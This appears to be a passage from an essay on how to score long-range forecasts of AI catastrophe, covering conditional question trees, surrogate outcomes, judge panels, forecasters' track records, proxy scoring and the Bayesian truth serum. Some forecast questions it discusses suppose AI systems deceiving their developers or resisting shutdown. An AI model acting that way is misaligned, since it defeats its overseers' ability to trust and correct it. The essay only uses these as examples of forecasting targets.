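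Their disagreement seems to be mainly about what happens after powerful AI arrives. In both groups, the median participant thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform people in over 95% of economically relevant areas by 2100. But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. When the institute asked about a wider range of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years, the median probability was 40% among the concerned and 30% among the sceptics. If those answers are sincere, no event by 2030 could have settled much of the disagreement.

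### What has come due

By early December 2026, none of the tree questions that the superforecasters had rated carefully, and none of the cruxes in the table above, had reached its deadline. The earliest deadlines are in 2030. Only one of the 75 tree questions has a 2026 date. It requires two of three things to happen: AI systems alone write three review articles in reasonably good journals, AI systems alone write three apps in commercial use, and over 70% of leading mechanical engineers say they couldn't do their research without AI. Checking the last would require a survey. The superforecasters didn't rate this question carefully, so even a clear answer would do little to test the ranking.

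Four more questions are dated 2027, but the criteria for two of them read "by 2030", so someone will have to decide which date applies.

Some questions could resolve before 2030. One question in the tree is whether AI will behave deceptively. It could resolve "yes" years early, because a leading lab's public report that one of its most advanced systems had done so would be enough. The question about deep-learning revenue could resolve "no" early, because one two-year period without a doubling would settle it. Anyone who checks these forecasts before the deadlines will see a biased sample, for the reasons Lehmann gives.

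### When the condition fails

If the indicator doesn't happen, the organizer voids the question about extinction given the indicator, and nobody gains or loses points on it. Forecasters still do best by reporting what they believe. A forecaster who believes 15% and reports 40% adds 0.25², or 0.0625, to her expected Brier penalty if the condition is met. Allowing for the chance that the question is voided, the misreport adds 0.0125 if the condition has a 20% chance and about 0.0006 if it has a 1% chance. When the condition is that unlikely, she has almost no reason to work carefully on her forecast.

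Careless answers about unlikely branches can badly distort a ranking. The superforecasters gave their top indicator only a 6% chance, and the outlier gave the second a 0.5% chance. Both high scores depend on estimates of risk in situations that forecasters think will probably never happen.

The organizer can give unlikely branches more weight. If a branch with a 1% chance is announced in advance to count a hundred times as much, a mistake there lowers a forecaster's expected score as much as the same mistake on an ordinary question. But the branch is still void 99 times out of 100, and in the remaining case its score could dominate everyone's total. The weight also must not depend on the chance the forecaster gives the branch, or the forecaster could change the weight by misreporting that chance.

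Another solution is to score the indicator and the distant event together. The forecaster at the start of this section would then report four probabilities:

| | Extinction by 2100 | No extinction by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Shutdown by 2030 | 3% | 17% |
| No shutdown by 2030 | 2% | 78% |

Exactly one of these outcomes will happen, so no question is void, and any strictly proper rule rewards an honest report. The four numbers also have to add up to 100%, which prevents contradictions. If there is a shutdown and humanity survives the century, her log penalty is −ln 0.17, or 1.77, which is the sum of 1.61 for giving the shutdown a 20% chance and 0.16 for giving survival an 85% chance after it. Joint scoring gives her no extra reason to think about unlikely branches, because they still affect her expected score only in proportion to their chance. It also can't be applied if AI causes extinction,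 because nobody will be left to score the forecast.

### A conditional probability is not an effect

A higher risk given an event doesn't mean that the event raises the risk. Suppose AI has a 25% chance of turning out to be dangerous, in which case the risk of catastrophe is 16%, and otherwise the risk is 1%. A law requiring safety tests would halve the risk in either case. Legislators are 80% likely to pass it if AI looks dangerous and 20% likely if it doesn't:

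| | Risk with the law | Risk without the law |
|---|---|---|
| Legislators respond to the danger | 4.8% | 2.2% |
| A coin toss decides | 2.4% | 4.8% |

In the first row, an honest forecaster rates a catastrophe more than twice as likely if the law passes as if it doesn't, even though she knows the law halves the risk. She does this because the law passing is a sign that AI looks dangerous. Someone who treated her forecasts as advice would oppose the law even though it helps.

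Rosenberg and colleagues recognized this ambiguity. Participants could have estimated the effect of an event with everything else held equal, or included whatever else they would infer from it about the world. The researchers think most did the latter, so they avoid saying whether participants considered an event good or bad in itself. Similarly, the interviewers in the trees study did not ask for causal links. This is fine if the purpose is to find warning signs, since a warning sign can be useful without causing the outcome.

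Forecasters can interpret the same event differently. If no AI system were both capable and aligned by 2070, the experts would raise their estimates of extinction risk by half on average. The superforecasters would lower theirs by about a fifth, perhaps because they took the condition to mean that no capable system existed at all. Forecasters can also interpret a question's wording differently. If a question asks whether an AI will resist being shut down, a worried forecaster may imagine a system defying a government, while a sceptic imagines a trivial incident that barely meets the criteria, so they give probabilities for different events.

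Warning shots, smaller AI disasters that come before any catastrophe, are an especially difficult case. In the trees study, the experts' estimate of extinction risk would nearly double if AI shut many people out of money, voting or other parts of life. Will Aldred, a reader of the institute's summary, asked why, since such a shock might persuade governments to act. The Forecasting Research Institute replied that very few experts had answered, and that they might not expect this kind of harm to provoke a strong response. It added that concerned participants in the other project would lower their forecasts after escalating disasters that killed many people.

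That is true of their more careful answers, but not of their quick ones. When they had ten minutes, the median forecast of catastrophe was 37% if the disasters happened and 23% if they didn't. In the later, more carefully worded version, the figures were 17% and 23%. Either the change in wording or the extra time reversed the direction of the update. A ranking based on quick answers could therefore include the right event but be wrong about whether it raises or lowers the forecast.

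If the aim is to compare decisions, the best remedy is to make some of them at random. In the second row of the table, the coin toss does not depend on how dangerous AI is, so the difference between the two forecasts is the law's effect.

Random decisions also solve a problem with voided questions. Suppose a company's board asks forecasters how risky it would be to release a product now or next year, then chooses the safer option. A forecaster who wants an early release can exaggerate the risk of waiting. If the board believes her, it releases the product now, voids the question about waiting and never penalizes the lie. The board could instead choose by lottery in 10% of cases, so that each option always has at least a 5% chance. It would then divide each penalty by the chance of choosing that option. Penalties for an option with a 5% chance would be multiplied by 20, so the average penalty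 for lying about it would be the same as if the board were certain to choose it.

Randomizing means the board must sometimes choose the option it believes is worse. That may be acceptable for small, frequent decisions, such as which of two testing procedures to use. But a lottery shouldn't decide whether to release a potentially catastrophic AI system, and nobody can randomly assign a war between major powers. So for most of the indicators in these two studies, forecasters can't use randomization to learn the causal effect.

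### The link to the distant event

Suppose two forecasters both give the shutdown a 20% chance by 2030 and extinction a 5% chance by 2100. If the shutdown happens, one will raise her extinction forecast to 15% and the other will raise hers to 6%. Their shutdown forecasts are identical, so they get equal penalties whether or not it happens. If it does, their extinction forecasts will differ by nine percentage points, and nothing about the shutdown will show which is better. A much better record on nearer events would be a reason to trust one of them more only if that skill carries over to forecasting extinction.

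McCaslin and colleagues propose asking participants again once the 2030 questions have resolved, to see whether their forecasts move as they predicted. This would be a useful test of the rankings. If a forecaster who expected to move from 5% to 15% stays at 5%, the indicator was less informative to her than her answers implied. But if she does move to 15%, that shows only that she correctly predicted how her own forecast would change.

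Longer trees offer a partial answer because graders can test every link except the last. For example, a forecaster might say that a disaster by 2050 is three times as likely if AI systems deceive their developers by 2030. A grader can check that forecast in 2050, but not the final link from the disaster to extinction. One tree gives only one observation for each link, so graders would need many trees on many subjects to find out whether people are generally good at judging such links. McCaslin and colleagues note that there is little evidence on how accurate conditional forecasts are, and that even their superforecasters often began with contradictory answers.

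The quickest way to get such evidence is to build trees for questions that resolve soon. The institute has run one experiment of this kind, on baseball games. Good results would show that people can state conditional probabilities accurately when they have thousands of earlier games to learn from. They would be weaker evidence about extinction, for which forecasters have no earlier cases.

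## Judging long-range forecasts by nearer outcomes

A grader who can't wait until 2100 can score a substitute within a few years. The substitute might be a measurement that tends to move with the distant outcome, a ruling by a panel of judges, or the forecaster's record on questions that have already resolved. Forecasters call it proxy resolution when a measurement or a ruling settles a question in place of the distant outcome. It is hard to know whether someone who scores well on a substitute is also right about the distant outcome.

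### Surrogate outcomes

Researchers testing a cancer drug want to know whether it helps patients live longer, but finding out can take years. They often measure tumor size instead, because it changes sooner. Tumor size is then a surrogate for survival. Economists similarly use children's test scores as a surrogate for their earnings as adults.

The statistician Ross Prentice proposed the standard condition for a valid surrogate in 1989. Once researchers know a patient's surrogate measurement, learning whether she received the drug must not change their forecast of her final outcome. In symbols,

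P(Y | S, W) = P(Y | S)

where W is the treatment, S is the surrogate and Y is the final outcome. The condition fails if the drug also affects survival in some way that bypasses tumor size.

A bypass can make a harmful treatment look helpful. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* describes a heart drug that won approval because it reduced ventricular arrhythmias, a type of irregular heartbeat associated with cardiac death. Later trials found that patients taking the drug were more likely to die of heart problems. To see how this can happen, suppose that 10% of patients with arrhythmias die within a year, compared with 4% of other patients, and that the drug halves the number with arrhythmias but has another effect that kills 3% of patients:

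| | Without the drug | With the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with arrhythmias | 40% | 20% |
| Deaths predicted from arrhythmias | 6.4% | 5.2% |
| Deaths from the drug's other effect | 0% | 3.0% |
| Total deaths | 6.4% | 8.2% |

Someone who looked only at arrhythmias would expect the drug to lower the death rate by 1.2 percentage points, but the drug raises it by 1.8. *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?* (2026) describes effects that bypass the surrogate as common in practice.

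A surrogate can also fail if it shares a hidden cause with the final outcome. People who use a website a lot in their first week tend to stay for years, partly because they have more free time. A redesign that gets everyone to click more in the first week doesn't give them more free time, so a prediction based on earlier users will overestimate how many stay. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) warns that this can happen even when the treatment's whole long-term effect passes through the surrogate.

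Using several surrogates together makes it less likely that an effect on the final outcome bypasses them all. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) combines them into a single prediction of that outcome. Suppose that in older records, each extra point in mathematics goes with $150 more in yearly earnings and each extra point in reading with $100 more. If an experiment with smaller classes raises mathematics scores by four points and reading scores by three, the predicted gain is 4 × $150 + 3 × $100, or $900 a year. This would be too low if smaller classes also raised earnings by improving skills that the tests don't measure, such as self-control. A given set of scores must also predict the same earnings in the experiment as in the older records.

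Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job-training program in California for which they already had nine years of results. They set aside the long-term results for one site, Riverside, and predicted them using data from three other sites. Their estimate from the first six quarters of results came close to the program's true effect on employment over nine years. This estimate was also more precise than the one from the full nine years, with a standard error 35% smaller. The test covered only one program in one state, and the researchers suggest building a library of surrogates that have worked across many studies.

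Broader tests have more mixed results. *Estimating long term treatment effects without long term outcomes*, a comparison covering nine trials in developing countries, found that surrogates underestimated positive long-term effects by 0.05 standard deviations on average. It also found that the error was no smaller when the surrogates predicted the outcome well in the older data, so a strong correlation in past records is not enough to make something a good surrogate.

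Website experiments provide many more cases, though over shorter periods. Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating for the Long Term*, cite a review of 200 experiments at Netflix, where the decision after two weeks would have matched the one after two months 95% of the time. But they describe a group of Facebook users for whom the company had switched off some filters against low-quality content. These users were more active than others after a month and less active after two years.

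For a forecast, the equivalent condition is that the distant outcome depends on the forecast's subject only through the surrogate. Suppose an organizer uses the earlier example, developers having to shut down a power-seeking AI system by 2030, as a surrogate for human extinction by 2100. She announces that she will record the risk of extinction as 15% if the shutdown happens and 2.5% if it doesn't, and will penalize each forecast by the square of its difference from the recorded risk. A forecaster who gives the shutdown a 20% chance does best to report 0.2 × 15% + 0.8 × 2.5%, or 5%.

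If she agrees with the organizer's two figures, 5% is also her true belief. Another forecaster might also give the shutdown a 20% chance but think that extinction would be 40% likely after it. His true belief is 10%, but he still does best to report 5%. The score is proper for predicting the recorded risk, but it gives him no reason to reveal that he disagrees about how likely extinction would be after a shutdown.

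The job-training study estimated the link between early and late employment using data on people whose late employment was already known. Nobody has a comparable record of civilizations that did or didn't go extinct after a warning sign, so the organizer's 15% and 2.5% can only be somebody's opinion. For general AI, researchers can study the link between test results and wider abilities, but it may change. If developers start training their systems on questions like those in a test, a score of 90% may no longer indicate the same abilities as it did in earlier systems.

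### Panels of judges

Some events have no clear measure, so the organizer appoints people to decide whether they have happened. In its 2022 existential-risk tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

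These are forecasts about what Bostrom will say as well as about AI. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 30% chance of general AI by some deadline. She expects the judge to recognize it 70% of the time if it exists, and to announce it mistakenly 5% of the time if it doesn't. Her best report is 0.3 × 70% + 0.7 × 5%, or 24.5%. In general, if she believes the event has probability p, and the judge says "yes" with probability a when it has happened and b when it hasn't, her best report is

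r = pa + (1 − p)b

A reader who knew a and b could calculate p from the reported forecast, but forecasters rarely publish them. The problem is worse for rare events. If the event has a 0.1% chance and the judge is right 90% of the time when it happens and 99% of the time when it doesn't, the best report is 1.09%, and more than nine tenths of that comes from the chance that the judge mistakenly says "yes".

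Adding judges helps if they make separate mistakes. If five judges are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 94% of the time. But if they all misread an ambiguous question in the same way, five judges are no better than one. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, a 2019 review by Open Philanthropy, quotes a 1964 forecast that a central data storage facility "with wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. The forecast came true in different decades depending on whether "wide" means thousands, millions or billions of people. A panel could choose one meaning, but forecasters would still have to guess which.

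The judges have incentives too. One may have publicly predicted the event, own shares in an AI company or worry about how colleagues will react. A biased judge is unlikely to be caught, because organizers use a panel when no later measurement will be available to check the ruling. The risk is greater when the judges are also forecasters, as in the institute's question about whether most of its own panel will agree that AGI exists. One member of a large panel can do little to make her own forecast come true, but members who share an outlook might be able to do so together.

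Judges can also distort forecasts if they are allowed to void questions they find too unclear to resolve. Suppose an event has a 30% chance of happening, and judges would void half of the cases in which it happens, because early examples are usually disputed, but none of the cases in which it doesn't. Then 15% of all cases would resolve "yes" and 70% would resolve "no". A forecaster who is scored only if the judges rule does best to report 15/85, or about 18%.

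An organizer can reduce these problems by choosing judges and their replacements in advance, paying them the same whatever they decide, and barring them from betting on the question. The judges could also rule on invented borderline cases before forecasting begins, so that forecasters can see how strict they are. The final ruling would still be a judgment rather than a measurement of the event, and over several decades both the judges and the usual meaning of a term like "general AI" are likely to change.

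### Do good short-range forecasters stay good?

The remaining substitute is the forecaster's own record. If the people who forecast the next two years well also forecast the next thirty well, readers could give more weight to their views on 2100. The best test would compare many people's accuracy over both periods on hundreds of varied questions, but no such study exists.

Open Philanthropy reviewed old forecasting exercises and found little evidence it could use. Many of the forecasts were too vague to check, and few came with probabilities. Most exercises had no simple method to compare the forecasters with, so a high success rate might only mean the questions were easy. Even precise forecasts could be hard to check decades later. In 1967, someone predicted that about 232 million people in the US would be at least 14 years old by 2000, but the two available sources disagreed substantially,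 and one counted only people aged 15 or over.

The organization also commissioned a new study of at least 400 old forecasts, but its results were hard to learn from for similar reasons. The review therefore shows that in 2019 there was almost no good evidence that long-range forecasting works or that it fails.

Some better evidence has appeared since. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, scored forecasts that people had made in 1988 and 1997 for the following 5, 10 and 25 years. Thirteen people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997. They estimated how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers, and the 1997 group also forecast changes to national borders. The table compares their Brier penalties with those for a forecast that gave every country the average rate of change, which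 the researchers knew only in hindsight:

| | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Nuclear weapons:** how often the answer was "yes" | 2% | 10% | 12% |
| Experts on nuclear weapons | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Other forecasters | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Average rate for every country | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| **Borders:** how often the answer was "yes" | 10% | 13% | 23% |
| Experts on borders | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
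| Other forecasters | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Average rate for every border | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

Penalties rise with time partly because more changes happen, so it is fairer to compare each group's penalty with the penalty for forecasting the average rate. The nuclear experts' penalty was about two thirds lower than this benchmark at 10 years and half lower at 25. On borders, forecasters' advantage over the benchmark shrank from about a third to an eighth, and expertise made no difference. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that nuclear weapons may be easier to forecast because building them depends on well-understood engineering.

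The nuclear experts led at all three horizons, but this is weaker evidence than it seems that skill on near questions carries over to distant ones, because the questions were cumulative and a single event could count several times. Pakistan's tests in 1998 made "yes" the right answer for all three periods in the 1997 forecasts. Only one of the nuclear changes, North Korea's test in 2006, came more than ten years after a forecast. Only the 13 people from 1988 had made forecasts that far ahead of it, and only four of them were experts. The countries that stayed non-nuclear also count as evidence, but Sweden and Brazil were not hard to forecast.

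The study has other limits, most of which Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge. They chose slow-changing subjects to give forecasters a fair chance. Forecasters spent about a minute on each country and could answer only in steps of 10 percentage points, and 65% of their answers were zero. Disputed rulings mattered little. Counting India as a nuclear power several years earlier left the five-year penalties unchanged, and counting a disputed change to the border between China and India raised the 25-year penalties from 0.15 to 0.17 for both experts and non-experts. The study shows that some people had useful foresight about one subject over more than a decade, but it can't show how common such foresight is.

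The 1997 group also estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. The nuclear experts gave 5% for the next 10 years and 11% for the next 25, while the others gave 13% and 18%. No one has used one, so the experts have the better scores. But a single use between 2007 and 2022 would have reversed the ranking, giving the experts an average Brier penalty of 0.40 against 0.37 for the others. The experts' better record also doesn't help much in choosing between the longer forecasts, because the two groups gave nearly the same answers for the next 100 years, 40% and 42%.

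### Accuracy by horizon on forecasting websites

Forecasting websites have far more data, but over shorter periods. One analysis covered about 47,500 predictions on PredictionBook, a site where hobbyists record their forecasts:

| Time until resolution | Predictions | Brier penalty | Expected penalty if perfectly calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 year | 36,248 | 0.162 | 0.138 |
| 1–3 years | 7,081 | 0.162 | 0.139 |
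| 3–5 years | 2,850 | 0.149 | 0.126 |
| Over 5 years | 1,369 | 0.140 | 0.118 |

Surprisingly, forecasts further ahead had lower penalties. This is probably because people asked different questions at longer horizons and answered them more confidently, as the last column shows, rather than because the distant future is easier to predict. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who always says 90% expects a penalty of 0.09, while one who always says 80% expects 0.16. The gap between the actual and expected penalties was between 0.022 and 0.024 at every horizon.

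The results on Metaculus were closer to what one would expect. The crowd's forecasts had a penalty of 0.151 on questions less than a year from resolution and about 0.17 on those further away. Another analysis compared forecasts on the same question, which removes differences in difficulty between questions. There, forecasts made further ahead were only slightly less accurate on both sites.

Events also happened less often than people predicted, and the difference grew with the horizon. Surprisingly-early bias would produce the opposite pattern. Even PredictionBook's most active users overestimated the chances of events more than a year away.

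These comparisons can show how accuracy changes over a few years for the questions people chose to ask, but not whether the best short-range forecasters were also the best long-range ones. The Metaculus data contained only the crowd's combined forecast, and neither analysis tracked the same people from short questions to long ones. There was also almost no data on forecasts of ten years or more.

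### Scoring the existential-risk tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament comes closer to the question that matters for AI risk, because the same people forecast both near-term events and human extinction. In 2025, the institute scored the 38 of its 172 questions that had resolved. These included four about AI benchmarks, which are standard tests of what AI systems can do. The table shows how much probability each group had given to what actually happened:

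| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

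Both groups underestimated progress, and the superforecasters did so by more. This fits an earlier experiment by the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, experts and superforecasters in that experiment underestimated progress on tests including MATH between 2021 and 2023.

The four results would favor the experts' forecasts by about 65 to 1 if they were independent, but they probably were not, since the same general improvement in AI led to all of them. If they count as a single surprise, the evidence is closer to the 3.7 to 1 from the Olympiad question alone. That is still a reason to trust the experts more about the speed of AI progress.

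It is a weaker reason to trust them about extinction, because a person can expect rapid progress and still think that people will keep control of AI. In the institute's later project with sceptics and worried experts, both sides thought it very likely that AI would outperform people by 2100, but they disagreed about the danger.

The experts' advantage also disappeared when the institute considered all the subjects together. Across the 38 questions, the most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant, and both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. On climate technology, the experts and superforecasters were both too optimistic, the experts more so. The experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters expected $4.50,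 but it cost $7.50.

Individual participants did not beat two simple methods, one that predicted no change and another that continued the current trend. These methods did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. Taking the median of participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median did not clearly beat continuing the trend.

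The institute then checked whether more accurate forecasters held different views about long-term risks than less accurate ones. The correlations between short-range accuracy and estimates of risks by 2100, including extinction, were all close to zero. Short-range accuracy therefore gave readers no reason to favour either the experts' median of 3% for extinction from AI or the superforecasters' 0.38%.

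Short-range skill may still be relevant to long-range forecasts. There were only 38 questions, many of them easy, so luck may account for much of the difference between people's scores. If lasting skill explained only a tenth of the variation in scores, a true correlation of 0.4 between skill and risk estimates would appear as about 0.13, which a study of 169 people could easily miss. Even a strong correlation would have shown only what good short-range forecasters believe about extinction, not whether they are right.

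There is also reason to doubt that the superforecasters' skill extends to very small probabilities. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers explain in *False Dichotomy Alert* that superforecasters earned their reputation in tournaments about events that experts considered between 10% and 90% likely. They expect the benefits of the same methods to shrink towards zero as events get rarer, though nobody knows how quickly.

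Testing people's forecasts of rare events would take a very large number of questions. Each time such an event doesn't happen, a forecast of 0.38% is favored over one of 3% by a likelihood ratio of only 1.03 to 1. Favoring the lower forecast by 20 to 1 would take about 112 independent events, none of which happened. A single event that did happen would favor the higher forecast by about 8 to 1.

The tournament's next set of questions, including the one about Bostrom and AGI, will resolve in 2030. The institute can then compare the same people's accuracy after about three years and after eight. Eight years is about a tenth of the time between the original forecasts and 2100.

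## Scoring forecasts against other forecasts

A grader who has neither an outcome nor a good substitute for it can compare a forecast with other people's forecasts, or compare one person's answers with each other. She can do this and pay the rewards as soon as the forecasts come in, even when the question is about human extinction, after which no one could be paid. But forecasters can agree with each other and give consistent answers and still be wrong.

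### Scoring against the crowd's average

Under proxy scoring, the grader treats the average of everyone else's forecasts as if it were the outcome. If a forecaster reports q and the others average m, her penalty might be (q − m)². The idea is that a crowd's average is usually more accurate than most of its members, because their errors partly cancel.

Suppose an event has a true chance of 20%. If the crowd's average differs from 20% only by random error unrelated to any one forecast, people who say 20% will get the lowest average penalty, as they would under the Brier score. But if the crowd shares a mistake and averages 10%, someone who says 20% gets a penalty of 0.01 and someone who says 10% gets zero.

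A forecaster therefore does best to report what she expects the average to be. This matches her own belief only if she has no reason to think the crowd will differ from her. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2025), a review of more than 25 such methods, notes that proxy scoring's inventors accept that it doesn't fully guarantee honesty.

Proxy scores are useful for finding skilled forecasters. Telling the Future, a forecasting newsletter, describes them as almost as effective for this as scores based on results. Lehmann describes a 2023 study of two past tournaments that used proxy scores for open questions and ordinary scores for resolved ones. The combination predicted forecasters' final accuracy better than their scores on resolved questions alone, especially when few questions had resolved. In one tournament, though, proxy scores alone had almost no predictive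 value.

These forecasters also expected to be scored against outcomes, so their data can't show how people behave when they are scored only against the crowd's opinion. Lehmann reports a more relevant experiment on unlikely events, in which people promised proxy scores forecast more accurately than people with no incentive, and about as accurately as people promised Brier scores.

### Reciprocal scoring

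*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes a version for small groups of skilled forecasters. The organizer recruits people with strong records and divides them into two groups that can't communicate with each other. Each person predicts the other group's median forecast, and her prize shrinks with the square of her error.

To explain why this should produce accurate forecasts, they first imagine three people, Anna, Bob and Charlie, forecasting how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. Each can answer zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious work. They win a prize only if all three give the same answer. They could settle on any of the three answers, because nobody gains by departing from it alone. But suppose Bob and Charlie know that Anna always works hard, and everyone expects hard work to lead to the same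 number. Then only 500 million can win, even though the organizer doesn't know that number in advance.

The truth is a natural meeting point for people who can't communicate, because each can find it separately. This argument depends heavily on careful people reaching the same number. That is plausible for next month's oil price, but much less so for extinction from AI, where skilled forecasters still disagreed widely after months of work.

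Karger and colleagues tested the method in June 2021 on questions that would resolve by the end of the month. After exclusions, 1,284 people from an online survey site forecast ten quantities, including COVID-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices. The researchers randomly told them either that nobody would score their forecasts, that they would be scored against the outcomes, or that they would be scored against the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters. In both scored groups, the five best forecasters won $100 each. In the unscored group, five people won the same amount by lottery. Seventeen superforecasters answered the same questions:

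| | Not scored | Scored against outcomes | Scored against superforecasters | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 433 | 423 | 428 | 17 |
| Error of the central forecast | −0.34 | −0.53 | −0.52 | −0.87 |
| Error across all five percentiles | −0.32 | −0.61 | −0.51 | −0.82 |
| Minutes spent | 37 | 41 | 44 | 135 |
| Sources used per question | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 2.0 |

All figures except the first row are medians. Errors are in standard deviations from the unscored group's mean, so lower is better. On the central forecasts, the two scored groups did equally well, and both beat the unscored group. Scoring against outcomes had a small, statistically significant advantage on the measure that combines all five percentiles. That measure deserves little weight because it adds up the squared distance of each percentile from the outcome, so a forecaster could improve her expected score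 by giving the same number five times instead of an honest range.

The experiment shows that people work harder and forecast better when they expect to be compared with good forecasters. It didn't test the circular part of the method. As Lehmann points out, in true reciprocal scoring the participants would have predicted a group like their own, but here they predicted a panel of experts, whom they may have trusted to be close to the truth. The superforecasters expected to be scored against the outcomes.

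A second study did use two groups that predicted each other's forecasts. In August 2020, two teams of about a dozen skilled forecasters spent two weeks estimating how many Americans would die of COVID-19 if the government immediately adopted any one of 11 policies or either of two combinations of them. Nobody can observe most of these outcomes. The teams ranked the policies similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.83 for deaths in 2020. They expected a combination of compulsory masks, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order to save the most lives, more than 40,000 that year.

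Some of this ranking fits later research. The forecasters thought that banning gatherings of more than 50 people would do little, and a study of 114 European regions also found restrictions on large gatherings among the least effective. But they ranked the stay-at-home order as the best single policy, and several later studies found only weak evidence for such orders. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15*, a blog post on the study, notes that even a close match with published research wouldn't be very impressive, because the forecasters could have found the best paper and repeated its results.

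The forecasts of total deaths are easier to check. The median forecast with no new policy was 280,000 deaths in 2020 and 110,000 in 2021. The actual totals were about 379,000 in 2020 and 317,000 in the first nine months of 2021. The forecasters agreed closely about the policies but greatly underestimated deaths, so agreement between independent teams is not a reliable sign of accuracy.

Of the 19 people who completed a survey afterwards, 12 said they had always reported exactly what they believed. The other seven said they had sometimes reported something else, with an average difference of about 15%.

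### Peer prediction and the Bayesian truth serum

Rewarding people for giving the same answer can encourage them to misreport their beliefs. Suppose an organizer asks many experts whether they expect a war between major powers this century. One expert has seen worrying evidence and expects a war, but she thinks only 34% of her colleagues will say "yes". If she is rewarded for matching a random colleague, she should say "no" to maximize her chance of a reward.

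Peer prediction, proposed in 2005, relies on an expert's evidence also changing what she expects other experts to say. Suppose everyone initially thinks it equally likely that 40% or 10% of experts have seen such evidence. An expert who has seen it now thinks the higher figure is 80% likely, so she expects 34% of her colleagues to say "yes". One who hasn't seen it expects 22%. If the organizer knows these numbers, he can ask each expert only for a "yes" or "no", convert her answer into a forecast of 34% or 22%, and use the Brier score to compare that forecast with a random colleague's answer. If the others are honest, an expert who has seen the evidence gets the best expected score by saying "yes", because her answer is then converted into the forecast she believes.

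The experts could do even better by all saying "no". Each would then get a penalty of 0.22², or 0.05, while an honest expert expects 0.22 or 0.17, depending on her evidence. The organizer also has to know what everyone believed at the start, which is rarely possible.

The Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec published in 2004, removes the need to know the starting beliefs. Each person gives her own answer and predicts what share of people will give each answer. If she chose answer k, her reward is

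ln(x_k / y_k) + Σⱼ xⱼ ln(pⱼ / xⱼ)

Here higher is better, xⱼ is the share of people who gave answer j, y_k is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions for answer k, and pⱼ is her own prediction for answer j. The first part rewards an answer that is more common than people predicted, and the second part rewards accurate predictions of the shares. (The general formula lets the organizer give the second part a different weight.)

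In the example, suppose 40% of the experts turn out to have seen the evidence, and everyone is honest:

| Answer | Actual share | Predicted share | Reward for the answer | Reward for the prediction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 40% | 26% | 0.42 | −0.01 | 0.42 |
| No | 60% | 73% | −0.20 | −0.08 | −0.28 |

"Yes" scores higher even though most people said "no", because it was surprisingly common. An expert who has seen the evidence doesn't know that "yes" will score higher, but expects to score 0.17 on average by answering "yes" and −0.12 by answering "no". An expert who hasn't seen it expects 0.02 from "no" and −0.33 from "yes". Both therefore do best by answering honestly, if the others do too and there are enough people that one answer doesn't affect the shares.

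Coordination is still a problem, though a smaller one. If everyone says "no" and predicts that everyone else will too, all the rewards are zero. The rewards for honest answers in the table also average zero, so the experts as a group lose nothing by agreeing to ignore their evidence.

The formula also requires a choice between separate answers, and it ignores how close those answers are to each other. Lehmann describes a study of long-range energy prices in which experts chose from seven ranges. For Australian oil prices, experts who forecast a rise of 11–25% or of more than 50% would have received high rewards, while those who forecast a rise of 26–50% would have received a negative one. No sensible measure of accuracy could produce that pattern, which suggests that the experts didn't share the starting beliefs the formula assumes.

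There is little evidence on whether the formula itself makes people honest. Most experiments didn't explain it and instead told participants that honesty would maximize their rewards, which Lehmann calls the "intimidation method". Telling people this does work. In one experiment, people donating real money gave 44% of their earnings, while people asked a hypothetical question said they would give 77%. When people heard the claim before answering the hypothetical question, they said 47%. But the claim might have worked just as well with any other formula, or without one.

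A later variation called choice-matching connects the distant question to one that will resolve soon. In Lehmann's example, people forecast how much of the world's energy will come from fusion in 2100 and whether a company will reach a fusion milestone by 2030. The organizer rewards each person partly for her own accuracy about 2030 and partly for the accuracy of others who gave the same answer about 2100. A fusion sceptic wants to be grouped with other sceptics because she expects them to be right about 2030. This works only if people's answers to the two questions are correlated. For forecasts of extinction from AI, an organizer couldn't use a question about how capable AI will become, because sceptics and worried experts largely agree about that.

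### Markets that settle themselves

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, apply the same idea to a market. Traders arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts and add their own. After each forecast, the market closes with a fixed probability. The organizer pays the earlier traders according to how much they moved the forecast towards the final one, and gives the last few a flat fee. If a trader changes the forecast from q₀ to q and the final forecast is r, she receives

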